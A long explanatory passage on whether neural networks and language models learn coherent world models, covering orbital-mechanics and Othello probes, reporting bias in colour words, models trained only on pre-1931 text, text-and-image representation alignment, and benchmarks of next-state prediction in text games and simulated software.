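In the taxi experiments, the tests matched the task the networks had trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's knowledge carries over to a new task. For comparison, Kepler could predict planets' positions by fitting ellipses, but Newton's law of gravitation also applied to problems unrelated to planets.

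Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It made very accurate predictions for new systems (R² above 0.9999). They then measured its inductive bias, meaning how it tends to generalise from little data.

In the four-junction town, for example, a researcher randomly labels each junction 0 or 1, fine-tunes the network on a few labelled routes, and has it predict the labels of other routes. She repeats this with many labellings. If the network generalises by junction, "N" and "E W N" should get the same label every time because they end at the same junction, while "N" and "E N" should often get different ones. For the orbits, the state consisted of masses, relative positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

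The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance does not appear at all. A simple method that received the true state recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

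A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so no network could work out the size of the force from the orbit alone. To allow for this, the researchers included two labelled points from each test orbit in the training data. Within an orbit, the force varies only with distance, so the unknown mass does not explain the failure.

Vafa and his colleagues concluded that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go". The team found a similar pattern in Othello, where networks fine-tuned to report the board often reported a wrong one that allowed the same next moves as the real one. Pre-training had led them to group boards by their legal moves, which is enough to predict the next legal move.

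A test that fine-tunes a network changes its weights, so it may damage what it is supposed to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning a model this way corrupts the physics it has learned.

### Kepler's model in place of Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa's team had encoded positions. That team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins were close together. It learned this only roughly. The best linear read-out of a coordinate from the token representations had an R² of 0.86, which is too imprecise to work out distances.

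Liu and colleagues trained new networks on exact coordinates and varied how many past positions they could see. With 100 positions, a probe could read the shape of the ellipse from the activations almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions the result was reversed, with 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Newton's laws explain why two are enough. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

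r₊₁ ≈ 2r₀ − r₋₁ − (GM r₀ / |r₀|³) Δt²

where r₋₁, r₀ and r₊₁ are the previous, present and next positions, and M is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue in a straight line, and the last is the sun's pull. A network that sees only two positions cannot fit an ellipse, so it has to compute the pull.

The networks with the longer context learned Kepler's model, which is coherent, and predicted orbits more accurately than the networks that represented the force. Training for prediction therefore did not favor Newton's model. But these networks had an easier task than Vafa's, with one planet at a time and the same solar mass throughout, so the result does not show that Vafa's original network was fitting ellipses.

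The choice between the models matters once an agent acts. When a spacecraft fires its engine, it leaves its ellipse, so extending the old curve gives the wrong path. A model of forces can account for the change by adding the engine's thrust to the sun's pull.

### How far the results apply to language models

These networks are small and trained on one kind of data, whereas a large language model is trained on text that includes many accounts of Newton's law. Vafa's papers include limited tests of large language models. The 2024 paper used puzzles about three people in three seats. "Ann is in seat 1, Bob is in seat 2" and "Cat is in seat 3, Ann is in seat 1" both describe the same seating arrangement, so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had one solution, but its compression score, which measures this consistency, was 0.21. Across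 eight models the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53.

In a 2025 test, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun. The gravitational force was given at ten of them, labelled only as an "outcome", and the models had to predict it at the rest. In the published example, a planet at (−26.06, −7.01) has an outcome of 0.0000291. Multiplying this by the squared distance from the sun, 728.3, gives 0.0212. Under Newton's law this product is the same all along the orbit, so dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other position gives the missing outcome. Most of the models' answers were poor. The training text for all three certainly covered the inverse-square law, so the models failed to recognise where it applied.

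These models are now more than a year old, and the researchers could afford to test only five solar systems. A newer benchmark, *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), puts language-model agents in simulated universes with altered physical laws. In one published run, an agent worked out that gravity weakened in proportion to distance rather than distance squared, and inferred that the universe had two dimensions. It missed a constant force that pushed everything north, and a judge gave its explanation 4 out of 10. The agent's result is far better than a formula containing a cosine of a cosine, but it comes from a single run.

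People's models of the world are also inconsistent. Many assume that Reno, Nevada, is east of Los Angeles because Nevada is east of California, but Reno is farther west. In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Ziming Liu notes that anyone can predict the flight of a ball without knowing Newton's equations. These examples show that the tests set a high standard. However, people can usually correct a bad map by looking at the street, while the taxi network had only its own list of turns.

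A partial model may also be enough for the task. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello networks to say whether black or white had more discs on the board. The pre-trained transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for an identical network without pre-training. Yet the pre-trained network had scored no better on the inductive-bias test, and had been worse at telling different boards apart. Across all the networks, though, better scores went with better performance on such new tasks. This is encouraging for RL because a representation that fails a strict test of coherence still made a new task much easier to learn.

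Grouping states by their legal moves can even be useful. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network represents junctions similarly when they have the same legal turns. When it confuses two such junctions, its next move is usually still legal, and it often recovers its position.

### Symbolic games and the physical world

In an essay in The Gradient, Benjamin Spiegel argues that a language model's success in Othello is little evidence that it can model the physical world. No description covers a kitchen as completely as a list of moves covers an Othello board, and sweeping a floor, unlike playing Othello, can't be done with pen and paper. Spiegel suspects that language models have memorised very abstract rules about symbols, which he calls a model of syntax.

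Spiegel's example is the sentence "The fridge is in the apple". A person rejects it because fridges are bigger than apples. A language model could reject it using a grammar rule that lets apples be in fridges but not the reverse, and a huge corpus could supply such a rule for every pair of things. But 10,000 nouns make almost 100 million ordered pairs, while storing one approximate size for each noun takes only 10,000 numbers and settles most of those pairs. Spiegel says that training favours whatever is easiest to learn, which here would be the sizes. A network that used them would have a small, crude model of physical objects. If his abstract rules can include sizes, the disagreement is mostly about the meaning of the word "syntax".

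Vafa's results support Spiegel's suspicion of rules of thumb, but not his distinction between symbols and the physical world. The shortest-path networks failed in a world made entirely of symbols, where the turns taken determine the junction reached. The random-walk network learned the layout of a real place from symbols alone. Beckmann and colleagues could predict the latitude and longitude of junctions from its representations with an R² of 0.988, although its training data contained no coordinates.

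Spiegel is right that sweeping a floor takes knowledge that descriptions of sweeping mostly lack. A robot's log of joint angles and grip forces would contain some of that knowledge, and the log is also a string of symbols.

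## What text leaves out or distorts about the world

Under the weak version of the objection, a language model's predictions should be accurate where writers describe the world accurately, but should match the writing instead of the facts where writers omit something or get it wrong. Researchers can test this on any subject for which they have a record of what people write and a separate measure of the facts. Several have chosen colour, because a network trained only on text has had no visual input.

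### Reporting bias

People seldom write down what their readers already know. The philosopher Paul Grice described this as a maxim of conversation, that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Text therefore mentions the unusual too often and the obvious too rarely, which researchers call reporting bias. For example, most people think of bananas as yellow, but "green banana" appears 332 per cent more often than "yellow banana" in Google's corpus of digitised books (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, *The World of an Octopus*, 2021).

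Let P(c) be the share of bananas with colour c, and m(c) the chance that someone writing about a banana of that colour mentions the colour. Among all the colours that writers mention, the share of c is then

T(c) = P(c) m(c) / Σ P(c′) m(c′)

Suppose bananas are either yellow or green, and 90 per cent of those that people write about are yellow. For "green banana" to appear 4.32 times as often as "yellow banana", writers must be about 39 times as likely to mention a banana's colour when it is green. A network trained only on these word pairs could not distinguish this from a world in which 81 per cent of bananas are green and writers mention both colours equally often. Other sentences would help, such as an instruction to wait until the skins turn yellow. Reporting bias therefore makes facts harder to infer from text, but not necessarily impossible.

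Paik and colleagues asked online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 basic colours. They sorted the objects into 198 with one typical colour, such as carrots, 208 with several, such as apples, and 115 that can be almost any colour, such as cars. They then had 14 text-only models (versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT) complete sentences like "Most bananas are". For each object, they compared each model's ranking of the colours with the workers' ratings and with counts of word pairs in books.

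| Objects | Share of mentions in books with a colour word | Model's correlation with people's ratings | Model's correlation with word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typical colour | 5.6% | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Several colours | 9.7% | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Any colour | 20.3% | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The first column of figures confirms that people mention colour least when it is most predictable. The other two columns show that the models' rankings were much closer to the text than to what people report when asked directly. On average, the 14 models' predictions for objects with one or several typical colours were even further from people's ratings than the word counts were. But the best version of RoBERTa was closer to the ratings than the counts were in all three groups, so it had corrected some of the bias.

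The ratings are also something people said, but the workers had to consider every colour, so they could not leave out the obvious one. Paik and colleagues had first tried to measure colours from photographs, but found the results unreliable because lighting varied and pixels were hard to match to colour names.

All these models are tiny by present standards. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) asked the same question about the far larger GPT-3 and PaLM, which named typical colours much more accurately than the small models. Their answers also followed human judgments more closely than they followed word counts. Large networks can presumably use less direct evidence, such as recipes and comparisons, that counts of neighbouring words miss. The 2021 result is therefore good evidence that reporting bias affects what networks learn, but it does little to show that text-only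 training makes such errors unavoidable.

### What text conveys about the senses

A network could be wrong about the colour of bananas and still be right about how colours relate to one another. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues took language models trained only on text and compared the distances between their representations of colour words with distances in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look. They found a significant match, which was closer for warm colours than for cool ones.

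Distances leave something open. If xᵢ is the position of colour i, then turning the whole space by a rotation R changes nothing:

|Rxᵢ − Rxⱼ| = |xᵢ − xⱼ|

A network could have the distances between all the colours right without connecting "red" to the output of a camera. Text supplies some connections, such as the colour of blood and the wavelength of red light. A robot would still have to learn which of its pixel values match a few colour words, but it could then get the rest of the colour space from text.

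Raja Marjieh and colleagues extended the comparison to six kinds of sensation: pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and timbre. They described pairs of stimuli in text, for example by giving the frequencies of two tones, and asked GPT models to rate how similar a person would find them. The models' ratings correlated with human ones in all six domains. The ratings also reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral of musical pitch, in which notes an octave apart sound alike. Both patterns appear in psychology textbooks, so the models may have relied partly on published results. GPT-4 had also trained on images, but it was not consistently better at colour than at the other senses.

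In a broader test, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues had language models rate 4,442 words that thousands of people had rated on the same scales. Some scales had little to do with the body, such as how pleasant or familiar a concept is. Others covered the senses, such as how much people experience something by touch or smell, or movement, such as how much an action involves the hand or the foot. The models' ratings matched people's most closely on the scales unrelated to the body, less closely on the sensory ones and least closely on the ones about movement.

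We would expect this order if a model's knowledge depends on what people put into words. Writers discuss at length whether a funeral is sad, but they rarely mention which muscles they use to open a door. Models also trained on images gave ratings closer to people's on the dimensions related to vision. Xu and colleagues compared commercial systems that differed in other ways too, so images may not account for the whole improvement. A rating also shows only that a model can describe an experience as people do. A model can know that people open doors with their hands without being able to turn the handle, which is relevant to the weak results of text pre-training in motor control.

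### Colour knowledge in people born blind

People born blind also learn about colour mainly from what others say. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared 20 of them with sighted adults in tasks about what animals look like. The two groups largely agreed about size, shape and skin texture. They disagreed most about colour, although sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words.

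The blind participants' answers suggested that they worked out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was and where it lived. Someone who knows that bats are mammals, for example, can infer that they have fur without being told. This works badly for colour, because related animals often differ in it. If the participants had simply remembered descriptions instead, they should have done best on colour.

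In a second study, from 2021, Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to name yellow as the colour of a banana. Yet both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, would probably share a colour, and that two cars might not. They also gave similar explanations, such as that a stop sign's colour serves a purpose. The blind adults had learned the general principles of colour from language more reliably than the individual facts.

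The banana answers resemble those of the small language models, probably for a similar reason. The comparison is also evidence against the idea that a learner can only repeat the testimony it learns from, since the blind participants drew sensible conclusions about objects that nobody had described to them. But they could also touch things, move among them and ask questions, so their success does not show that text alone would have been enough. On the other hand, a language model has read far more about colour than any person could hear in a lifetime.

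### Whether text and image models converge

Researchers can compare a language model with a network trained on images instead of with people. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that the internal representations of different networks become more alike as the networks grow, even when one is trained on text and the other on images. They think the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms. If they are right, a large enough network could learn much the same model of the world from text as from photographs.

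Their main evidence uses a collection of 1,024 images from Wikipedia, each with a caption. For each pair, the experimenter finds the 10 images that the vision model represents most similarly to the image, and the 10 captions that the language model represents most similarly to the caption. The alignment score is the overlap between the two lists:

sᵢ = |Nᵃ(i) ∩ Nᵇ(i)| / k

Here Nᵃ(i) and Nᵇ(i) are the sets of the k nearest neighbours of pair i in the two models, with k = 10. A score of 1 means that every pair has the same neighbours in both models. In this collection, better language models had higher scores.

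Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with one vision model and one language model and got a score of 0.135, meaning that the lists of 10 shared 1.35 items on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance. The overlap is real, but a collection of 1,024 items is sparse. If it contains only a few cars, both models will pair each car with the others because nothing else is as similar.

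When Koepke and colleagues searched a collection of 15 million items, the score for text and images fell to 0.008. With so many cars to choose from, for example, the vision model might pick one photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are reasonable, but they don't match. Two vision models, or two language models, still agreed well in the larger collections, scoring between 0.35 and 0.62, so having more items to choose from doesn't fully explain the low score for text and images.

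When the lists grew with the collection, so that each contained the nearest 1 per cent, the score for text and images stayed stable. The original experiment's lists, at ten out of 1,024, also covered about 1 per cent, so it had measured agreement about broad categories, such as cars as opposed to churches. That agreement holds in larger collections.

Short captions leave out much of what an image shows, so Koepke and colleagues also tried captions of up to 500 words. Agreement between the language and vision models rose with caption length up to 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. On a measure that compares all the distances between items, it reached 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two vision models. On a measure that mostly reflects the broadest differences, it reached 83 to 92 per cent. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of network represent fine detail consistently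 but organise it differently.

Another criticism is statistical. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues found that similarity scores can rise with model size and the number of layers compared, even without a real increase in similarity. They corrected for this with a baseline in which images and captions were shuffled so that they no longer matched. After the correction, measures of overall geometry lost most of their upward trend, but agreement about which items are neighbours still rose with scale. They call this an "Aristotelian" view in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Koepke and colleagues reply that the neighbourhoods in that test were again about 1 per cent of the collection, and so reflect the same broad categories.

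The prediction that better language models will align better with vision has also held up only in part. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, alignment still rose somewhat as models got better at predicting text, but levelled off as their scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge improved.

Even the agreement that remains has two possible explanations. One is that cars and churches differ in the world, so any good learner might separate them. The other is that people choose to photograph and write about many of the same things, for the same reasons. Koepke and colleagues say that category-level agreement is "expected from overlapping internet data". The vision model in their main experiments, DINOv2, learned from images without captions, so it cannot have copied its categories from text, but people had still chosen which of those images to take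 and keep.

A fairer test would use images that nobody selected, such as frames from cameras that point in random directions. If a vision model trained on these still grouped things as language models do, human selection would be a less likely explanation for the agreement. If it devoted most of its capacity to clouds and asphalt, photographers' choice of subjects would explain much of the present agreement. Either way, agreement between networks doesn't show that they are accurate, since two networks can make the same mistake. It also provides little evidence about transition models, because a caption and a photograph both describe a single moment.

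### Models trained only on old text

People describe the world differently now than they did in 1913, though the laws of nature are the same. A language model trained only on text from before a certain date therefore provides a natural experiment. If its answers follow the descriptions of its period, it should share that period's mistakes. If it works out the facts behind those descriptions, it might correct some of the mistakes from evidence already in print.

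The largest such model that its makers have described in detail is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including newspapers, patents and scientific journals. Its "modern twin" has the same architecture and training compute but was trained on present-day web pages. The Decoder reports that talkie's answers treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

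Levine and colleagues measured talkie's loss, in bits per byte, on short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. A higher loss means the model predicted the text less well. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a similar rise around the cut-off of their own model, TypewriterLM, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A modern model's loss stayed roughly flat over the whole period.

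Both results show that the models' predictions depend on the date of their text. They don't show that the models hold false beliefs, because nobody in 1913 could have known about the events of 1963, and unfamiliar names and words also raise the score. According to its model card, *GPT-1905*, a smaller model trained on text from before 1905, has knowledge of Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron but not of special relativity. This is ignorance of a later discovery rather than an error about the physics of the time, and most physicists in 1904 shared it.

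A better test would use a question that most writers of the period got wrong, even though the evidence available to them could have answered it. Continental drift is a good candidate. Texts published by 1930 described the matching coastlines and fossils on either side of the Atlantic, and also included the arguments of the many geologists who rejected the theory. A model that favoured drift would have weighed the evidence differently from most of the writers it learned from. Levine and colleagues mention a harder version from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, but they don't report that any model has done so.

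They did find that talkie could go slightly beyond its corpus. They gave it several examples of programs in Python, a language created some six decades after the newest text in that corpus, and asked it to write others. It managed only very simple programs and did far worse than models trained on the web. In one success, it turned a cipher's encoding function into a decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of the idea that one operation can undo another, which people had written about before 1931.

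Old text also seems to teach many of the same general skills as new text. Talkie did about as well as its twin trained on modern text at basic language understanding and working with numbers. It did worse on average across standard tests, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

Wording also affects the results. Luo and colleagues took questions about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude rewrite some of them in the prose of the early 19th century or before. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 per cent, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36 to 40 per cent. The activities are the same in either style, so at least part of what looks like knowledge of them depends on how people write about them. However, the rewritten set was smaller than the original, and rewriting may have made some questions harder.

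Keeping later knowledge out of these models is difficult. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, even though it also produces answers doubting that the war would take place. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a periodical that began before 1913 but continued long afterwards. They warn that later social values could leak in too, and would be harder to detect than later events. Talkie's makers also used Claude to judge its answers when they trained it to hold conversations, which they admit influenced its behaviour. When a model trained on old text corrects a mistake from that period, the correction may have been in its training data.

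People in the same era also held different beliefs. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, built a benchmark of 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, with answers from texts of the time. In one question, the model has to answer as the Indian historian Baman Das Basu would about how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. Basu wrote in 1922 that Indians had started it before Macaulay, whereas the colonial government had called Macaulay's role decisive in an 1882 report.

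One version of the test compared the probability a model gave the authentic answer with the probabilities it gave several wrong ones. When the task was to fill a gap in a text, talkie gave the authentic answer the highest probability 39.5 per cent of the time, and its modern twin 18.2 per cent. Because the two networks are otherwise alike, this is strong evidence that the training text shapes which answers a model rates as likely. When the models had to write their own answers, the historical ones could not match commercial systems, but those systems are far better at writing, so the result doesn't mean that they represent the period better. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had earlier found that examples of old prose were not enough to make a modern model write in the style of the period.

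*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns against treating a model trained on historical text as a person from the past, because literate and well-connected people wrote most of the text that survives. Almost 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from books in Harvard's libraries. If farm workers in 1900 knew something that no author recorded, a model can't learn it from this corpus.

### What images and video add

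Most leading models now accept images as well as text, but many still learned most of what they know from text. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Language Modeling* that most current methods for building a model that both reads and produces images start from a network already trained on language. Researchers then cannot tell which abilities came from the images.

Tong's team, from Meta's FAIR laboratory and New York University, therefore trained new networks on text and visual data together. The team calls text "a lossy compression of reality" that misses much of the physics, geometry and causality of the world. The networks learned to predict the next token of text and to generate images or frames of video. The team mainly compared training on 520 billion tokens of text alone with training on the same amount of text plus 520 billion visual or mixed tokens. The networks were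 not trained entirely from scratch, because they received images through SigLIP 2, a separate encoder already trained on captioned pictures.

Adding video without captions did not make the networks worse at predicting text, and it made them very slightly better on web pages like those in the training data. Adding captioned images made them somewhat worse, which the researchers attribute to the unusual style of captions. The larger benefit came from adding text, which improved the images that the networks generated.

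The large amount of video did little for language because language was measured by text prediction. Knowledge improves a network's score on that test only where it helps to predict what people write. If nearly all writers leave out the colour of a banana, a network gains almost nothing on the test by having seen one. To find out what the network learned from the video, researchers have to test it on things that text omits.

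Tong and colleagues used a navigation task. The network received four frames from a robot's camera and a movement, written as numbers in ordinary text, and had to generate the view that would follow. The network was therefore a transition model in the RL sense, with images as states. To plan a route, the researchers tried many sequences of movements in the model and kept those whose predicted final view was closest to a picture of the goal.

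A network trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of general data planned better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. General video helped most, but text and captioned images helped too. In another experiment, the researchers held the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data. Performance was competitive at 1 per cent, and larger shares added almost nothing. Evidently, the network had learned most of what it needed to know about how scenes change by training on material that contained no record of a robot's movements. It even produced plausible frames for "get out of the shadow!", an instruction unlike the commands in its training data.

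This is direct evidence that pre-training can supply much of a transition model, but the network had seen a lot of video, so the result doesn't show that text alone would do the same. Tong and colleagues also didn't train the network further with RL, so they didn't measure how much the pre-training would reduce trial and error.

Learning from images also takes more data. Tong and colleagues estimated that the best amount of training data grows with the amount of computation, C, as C^0.53 for language and C^0.63 for vision. This means that the ideal ratio of visual data to text grows with the number of parameters in the network, N, as roughly N^0.57. Compared with a network of 1 billion parameters, one with 100 billion needs about 14 times as much visual data for each token of text, and one with a trillion about 51 times. Dividing the network into specialised parts, of which only a few process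 each token, narrowed the gap between the two exponents from 0.10 to 0.05.

Sergey Levine's point about the street camera suggests one reason for the difference, which is that nobody has picked out in advance what matters in the view. Video can therefore supply some of what text omits. Someone who films a kitchen records the colour of the bananas even if they wouldn't think to mention it.

Video also leaves things out, because people choose where to point the camera and it records only some of what a person senses. A video of someone washing up can show a wet plate slipping, but not how hard the person was gripping it. A forum post, *LLMs are stuck in Plato's cave*, lists touch, temperature, smell and the sense of the body's position among the inputs that most models lack. The post argues that inferring these things from words and pictures would be much harder than sensing them directly,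 though it doesn't claim that a network could never do it.

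## Whether language models can predict the results of actions

Sutton's main complaint about language models is that they cannot predict what will happen. Researchers have tested this directly by describing a situation and an action to a model and asking what happens next, mostly in text-based games and simulated software, where a program computes the true answer. Models with no special training on these environments predict many results correctly, and training on records of actions and their results makes them much better. It is less clear that better predictions make a better agent.

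### Next-state prediction

In a next-state prediction test, the model reads the record of an episode up to some step, together with the next action, and predicts the environment's response. The response may reveal only part of the new state. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the state of a computer but may print nothing informative. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) therefore separates what happens from what the agent observes. For a finite set of states, this gives

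P(o′ | s, a) = Σ Ω(o′ | s′) P(s′ | s, a)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the transition model, Ω(o′ | s′) is the probability that the new state s′ produces the observation o′, and the sum runs over all possible new states. A model may correctly predict that the key will open the door and still get the observation wrong, because it hasn't learned how this game words its replies.

Planning requires predicting several steps ahead, so the model has to base later predictions on its earlier ones. If it wrongly predicts that the key is in the drawer, its later predictions will assume the key is there. If each prediction is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n predictions in a row are right is pⁿ. At 77 per cent accuracy, a model gets all ten steps of a ten-step sequence right about 7 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it gets all 50 steps of a 50-step sequence right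 about 95 per cent of the time. The formula treats all errors as equally serious, although a mistake about where the key is can ruin a plan, while a mistake in wording may do no harm.

### Predictions in five text environments

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in five environments. ALFWorld simulates household tasks, such as cooling a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. ScienceWorld simulates simple laboratory experiments, and TextWorld generates text adventures with rooms, keys and doors. WebShop simulates an online shop, and StableToolBench imitates the responses of software tools.

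The researchers gave some models only a prompt, with either no examples or three examples of actions and their results. They also trained two small models, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the environment's next response. The training data for each of the three games was 40,000 episodes played by GPT-4o, including failed ones. WebShop had 70,000 episodes, and StableToolBench had 160,000 single exchanges. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly and correctly stated whether the task was complete.

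| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1% | 13.1% | 9.2% | 46.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1% | 49.4% | 44.3% | 65.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7% | 56.8% | 17.7% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on transitions | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% | 48.9% |

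Guessing words at random would not reproduce a game's exact reply, so the prompted models clearly have some information about what the actions do. A stricter comparison would be with a program that always answers "Nothing happens", which would get some predictions right because many actions in ALFWorld produce that reply. Comparing the models' accuracy with that program's would show how much of it comes from the harder cases.

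Exact matching can also make a model look worse than it is. In one TextWorld episode, the agent examines a wooden door. The real game replies "it is what it is, a wooden door", while the trained model predicts that the door "looks well-built". The prediction counts as wrong, even though the door is the same in both. Li and colleagues therefore treat the TextWorld scores as a lower bound. On StableToolBench, where replies vary a lot, they also measured the word overlap between predicted and real replies. The trained Qwen model scored 79 per cent, and the prompted models scored between 6 and 14 per cent.

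GPT-5's results suggest that wording matters a great deal. Without examples, it did worse in ALFWorld than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, which scored 45.2 per cent, but with three examples it did better. Li and colleagues conclude that the models already contain knowledge of how the environments work and can adapt it quickly. Three examples can show only a few of a game's rules, but they also show how its replies are worded, so GPT-5 probably already contained knowledge of many of the results before it saw the examples.

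The test is also easier because, in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the model receives a full description of the starting state, including things the agent cannot see. In one ALFWorld kitchen, the description lists cabinet 3 as closed and containing a mug. To predict what the agent will see on opening it, the model only has to find that line and check that nobody has moved the mug. The test therefore measures whether a model can keep track of changes from a known start. TextWorld provides no such description, so even perfect knowledge of its rules would not reveal what is in the next room.

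The trained model's scores show that 7 billion parameters are enough to predict ALFWorld almost perfectly, so larger models that do worse must lack some information or fail to use it. But the trained models all started from pre-trained weights, so we cannot infer from their scores how many episodes a network without pre-training would have needed.

### Simulated episodes of many steps

Li and colleagues next checked whether the trained models stayed accurate over whole episodes. They let an agent play a game in which the trained model supplied every response, then replayed the agent's actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio divides the success rate of the replayed actions by the agent's success rate when it plays in the real environment:

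CR = success of replayed actions / success in the real environment

A ratio near 1 means plans made in the simulated game work about as well as those made in the real one. In ALFWorld, seven agents succeeded in 61.5 per cent of real games on average, and their replayed actions succeeded in 59.2 per cent, a ratio of 0.96 with Qwen2.5-7B as the simulator. The ratio was 0.91 in ScienceWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld.

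With 70.6 per cent accuracy, the model would get ten TextWorld steps in a row right only about 3 per cent of the time, so the TextWorld ratio would be surprising if all errors mattered equally. Many of the errors must have been harmless differences in wording. The published TextWorld task also lists the steps in order, from opening the trunk to putting the milk on the stove. An agent can follow these instructions even if the simulated rooms are partly wrong, so the ratio is better evidence about the model in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, where the agent has to find out more for itself.

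In ALFWorld, the model also handled room types that were not in its training data, with a ratio of 0.96. It had therefore learned more than the layouts of particular houses, though it again received the starting state of each new house.

WebShop was harder, with a ratio of 0.67. When the agent types a search, the simulator has to produce the list of products the shop would return, but general knowledge about shopping doesn't reveal what a particular shop stocks. When Li and colleagues started each simulated episode with real search results, the ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The model could predict fairly well how the shop's pages respond to clicks, and mainly lacked the catalogue.

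The simulator was also less reliable for weaker agents, which took actions that GPT-4o seldom took. In ScienceWorld, a simulator trained on 4,000 of GPT-4o's episodes had a ratio of 0.49 for the GPT-4o-mini agent. Training on the same number of episodes from four agents, not including GPT-4o-mini, raised this to 0.81. The taxi network trained only on shortest paths failed after detours for a similar reason.

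Even an imperfect simulator can help an agent avoid mistakes. An agent in WebShop cannot undo a purchase, so Li and colleagues let it use the trained model to predict whether buying the product would complete the task. If the model predicted failure, the agent kept shopping. With up to four checks, the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 61 to 65 per cent and that of GPT-5 from 51 to 54 per cent. More checks did not always help. GPT-4-turbo improved from 18 to 33 per cent with two checks, but only to 26 per cent with 50.

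### Models released in 2026

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this research, calls the large difference between prompted and trained models one of the field's most consistent findings. It reports that even strong prompted models have trouble with arithmetic and changes that happen on their own, such as a pot cooling while the agent is elsewhere.

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results for newer models in *EnvSimBench*. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 400 actions in 167 simulated software systems, such as one that manages mutual funds. The prompt contained all the system's stored data, the command and the code that carries it out. The model had to list every change to the data.

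When the command changed nothing, the models were right 97 to 100 per cent of the time, but a program that always predicted no change would have scored 100 per cent on these cases. When the command changed something, the models predicted the complete result correctly only 10 to 23 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell from 22 per cent for one or two changes to 8.5 per cent for three to six and 4 per cent for seven or more.

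Part of this decline is expected because errors compound. A model that gets each change right 80 per cent of the time will get five right together only 33 per cent of the time. Compounding cannot explain all of the decline, because DeepSeek failed on most commands with just one or two changes. Some results may also have been impossible to predict, since they could depend on the clock time when the program ran.

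The models answered without extended reasoning, which makes it much harder to follow a program line by line. Because the prompt included the code, the task required little knowledge of the world. The models had to apply known rules exactly, which Sutton would class as computation. The low scores are a reason not to use these models as simulators in this way, but weak evidence that they learned too little about consequences from text.

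Developers have also begun to train models directly to predict the results of actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict the next observation in seven domains, including web search and software tools.

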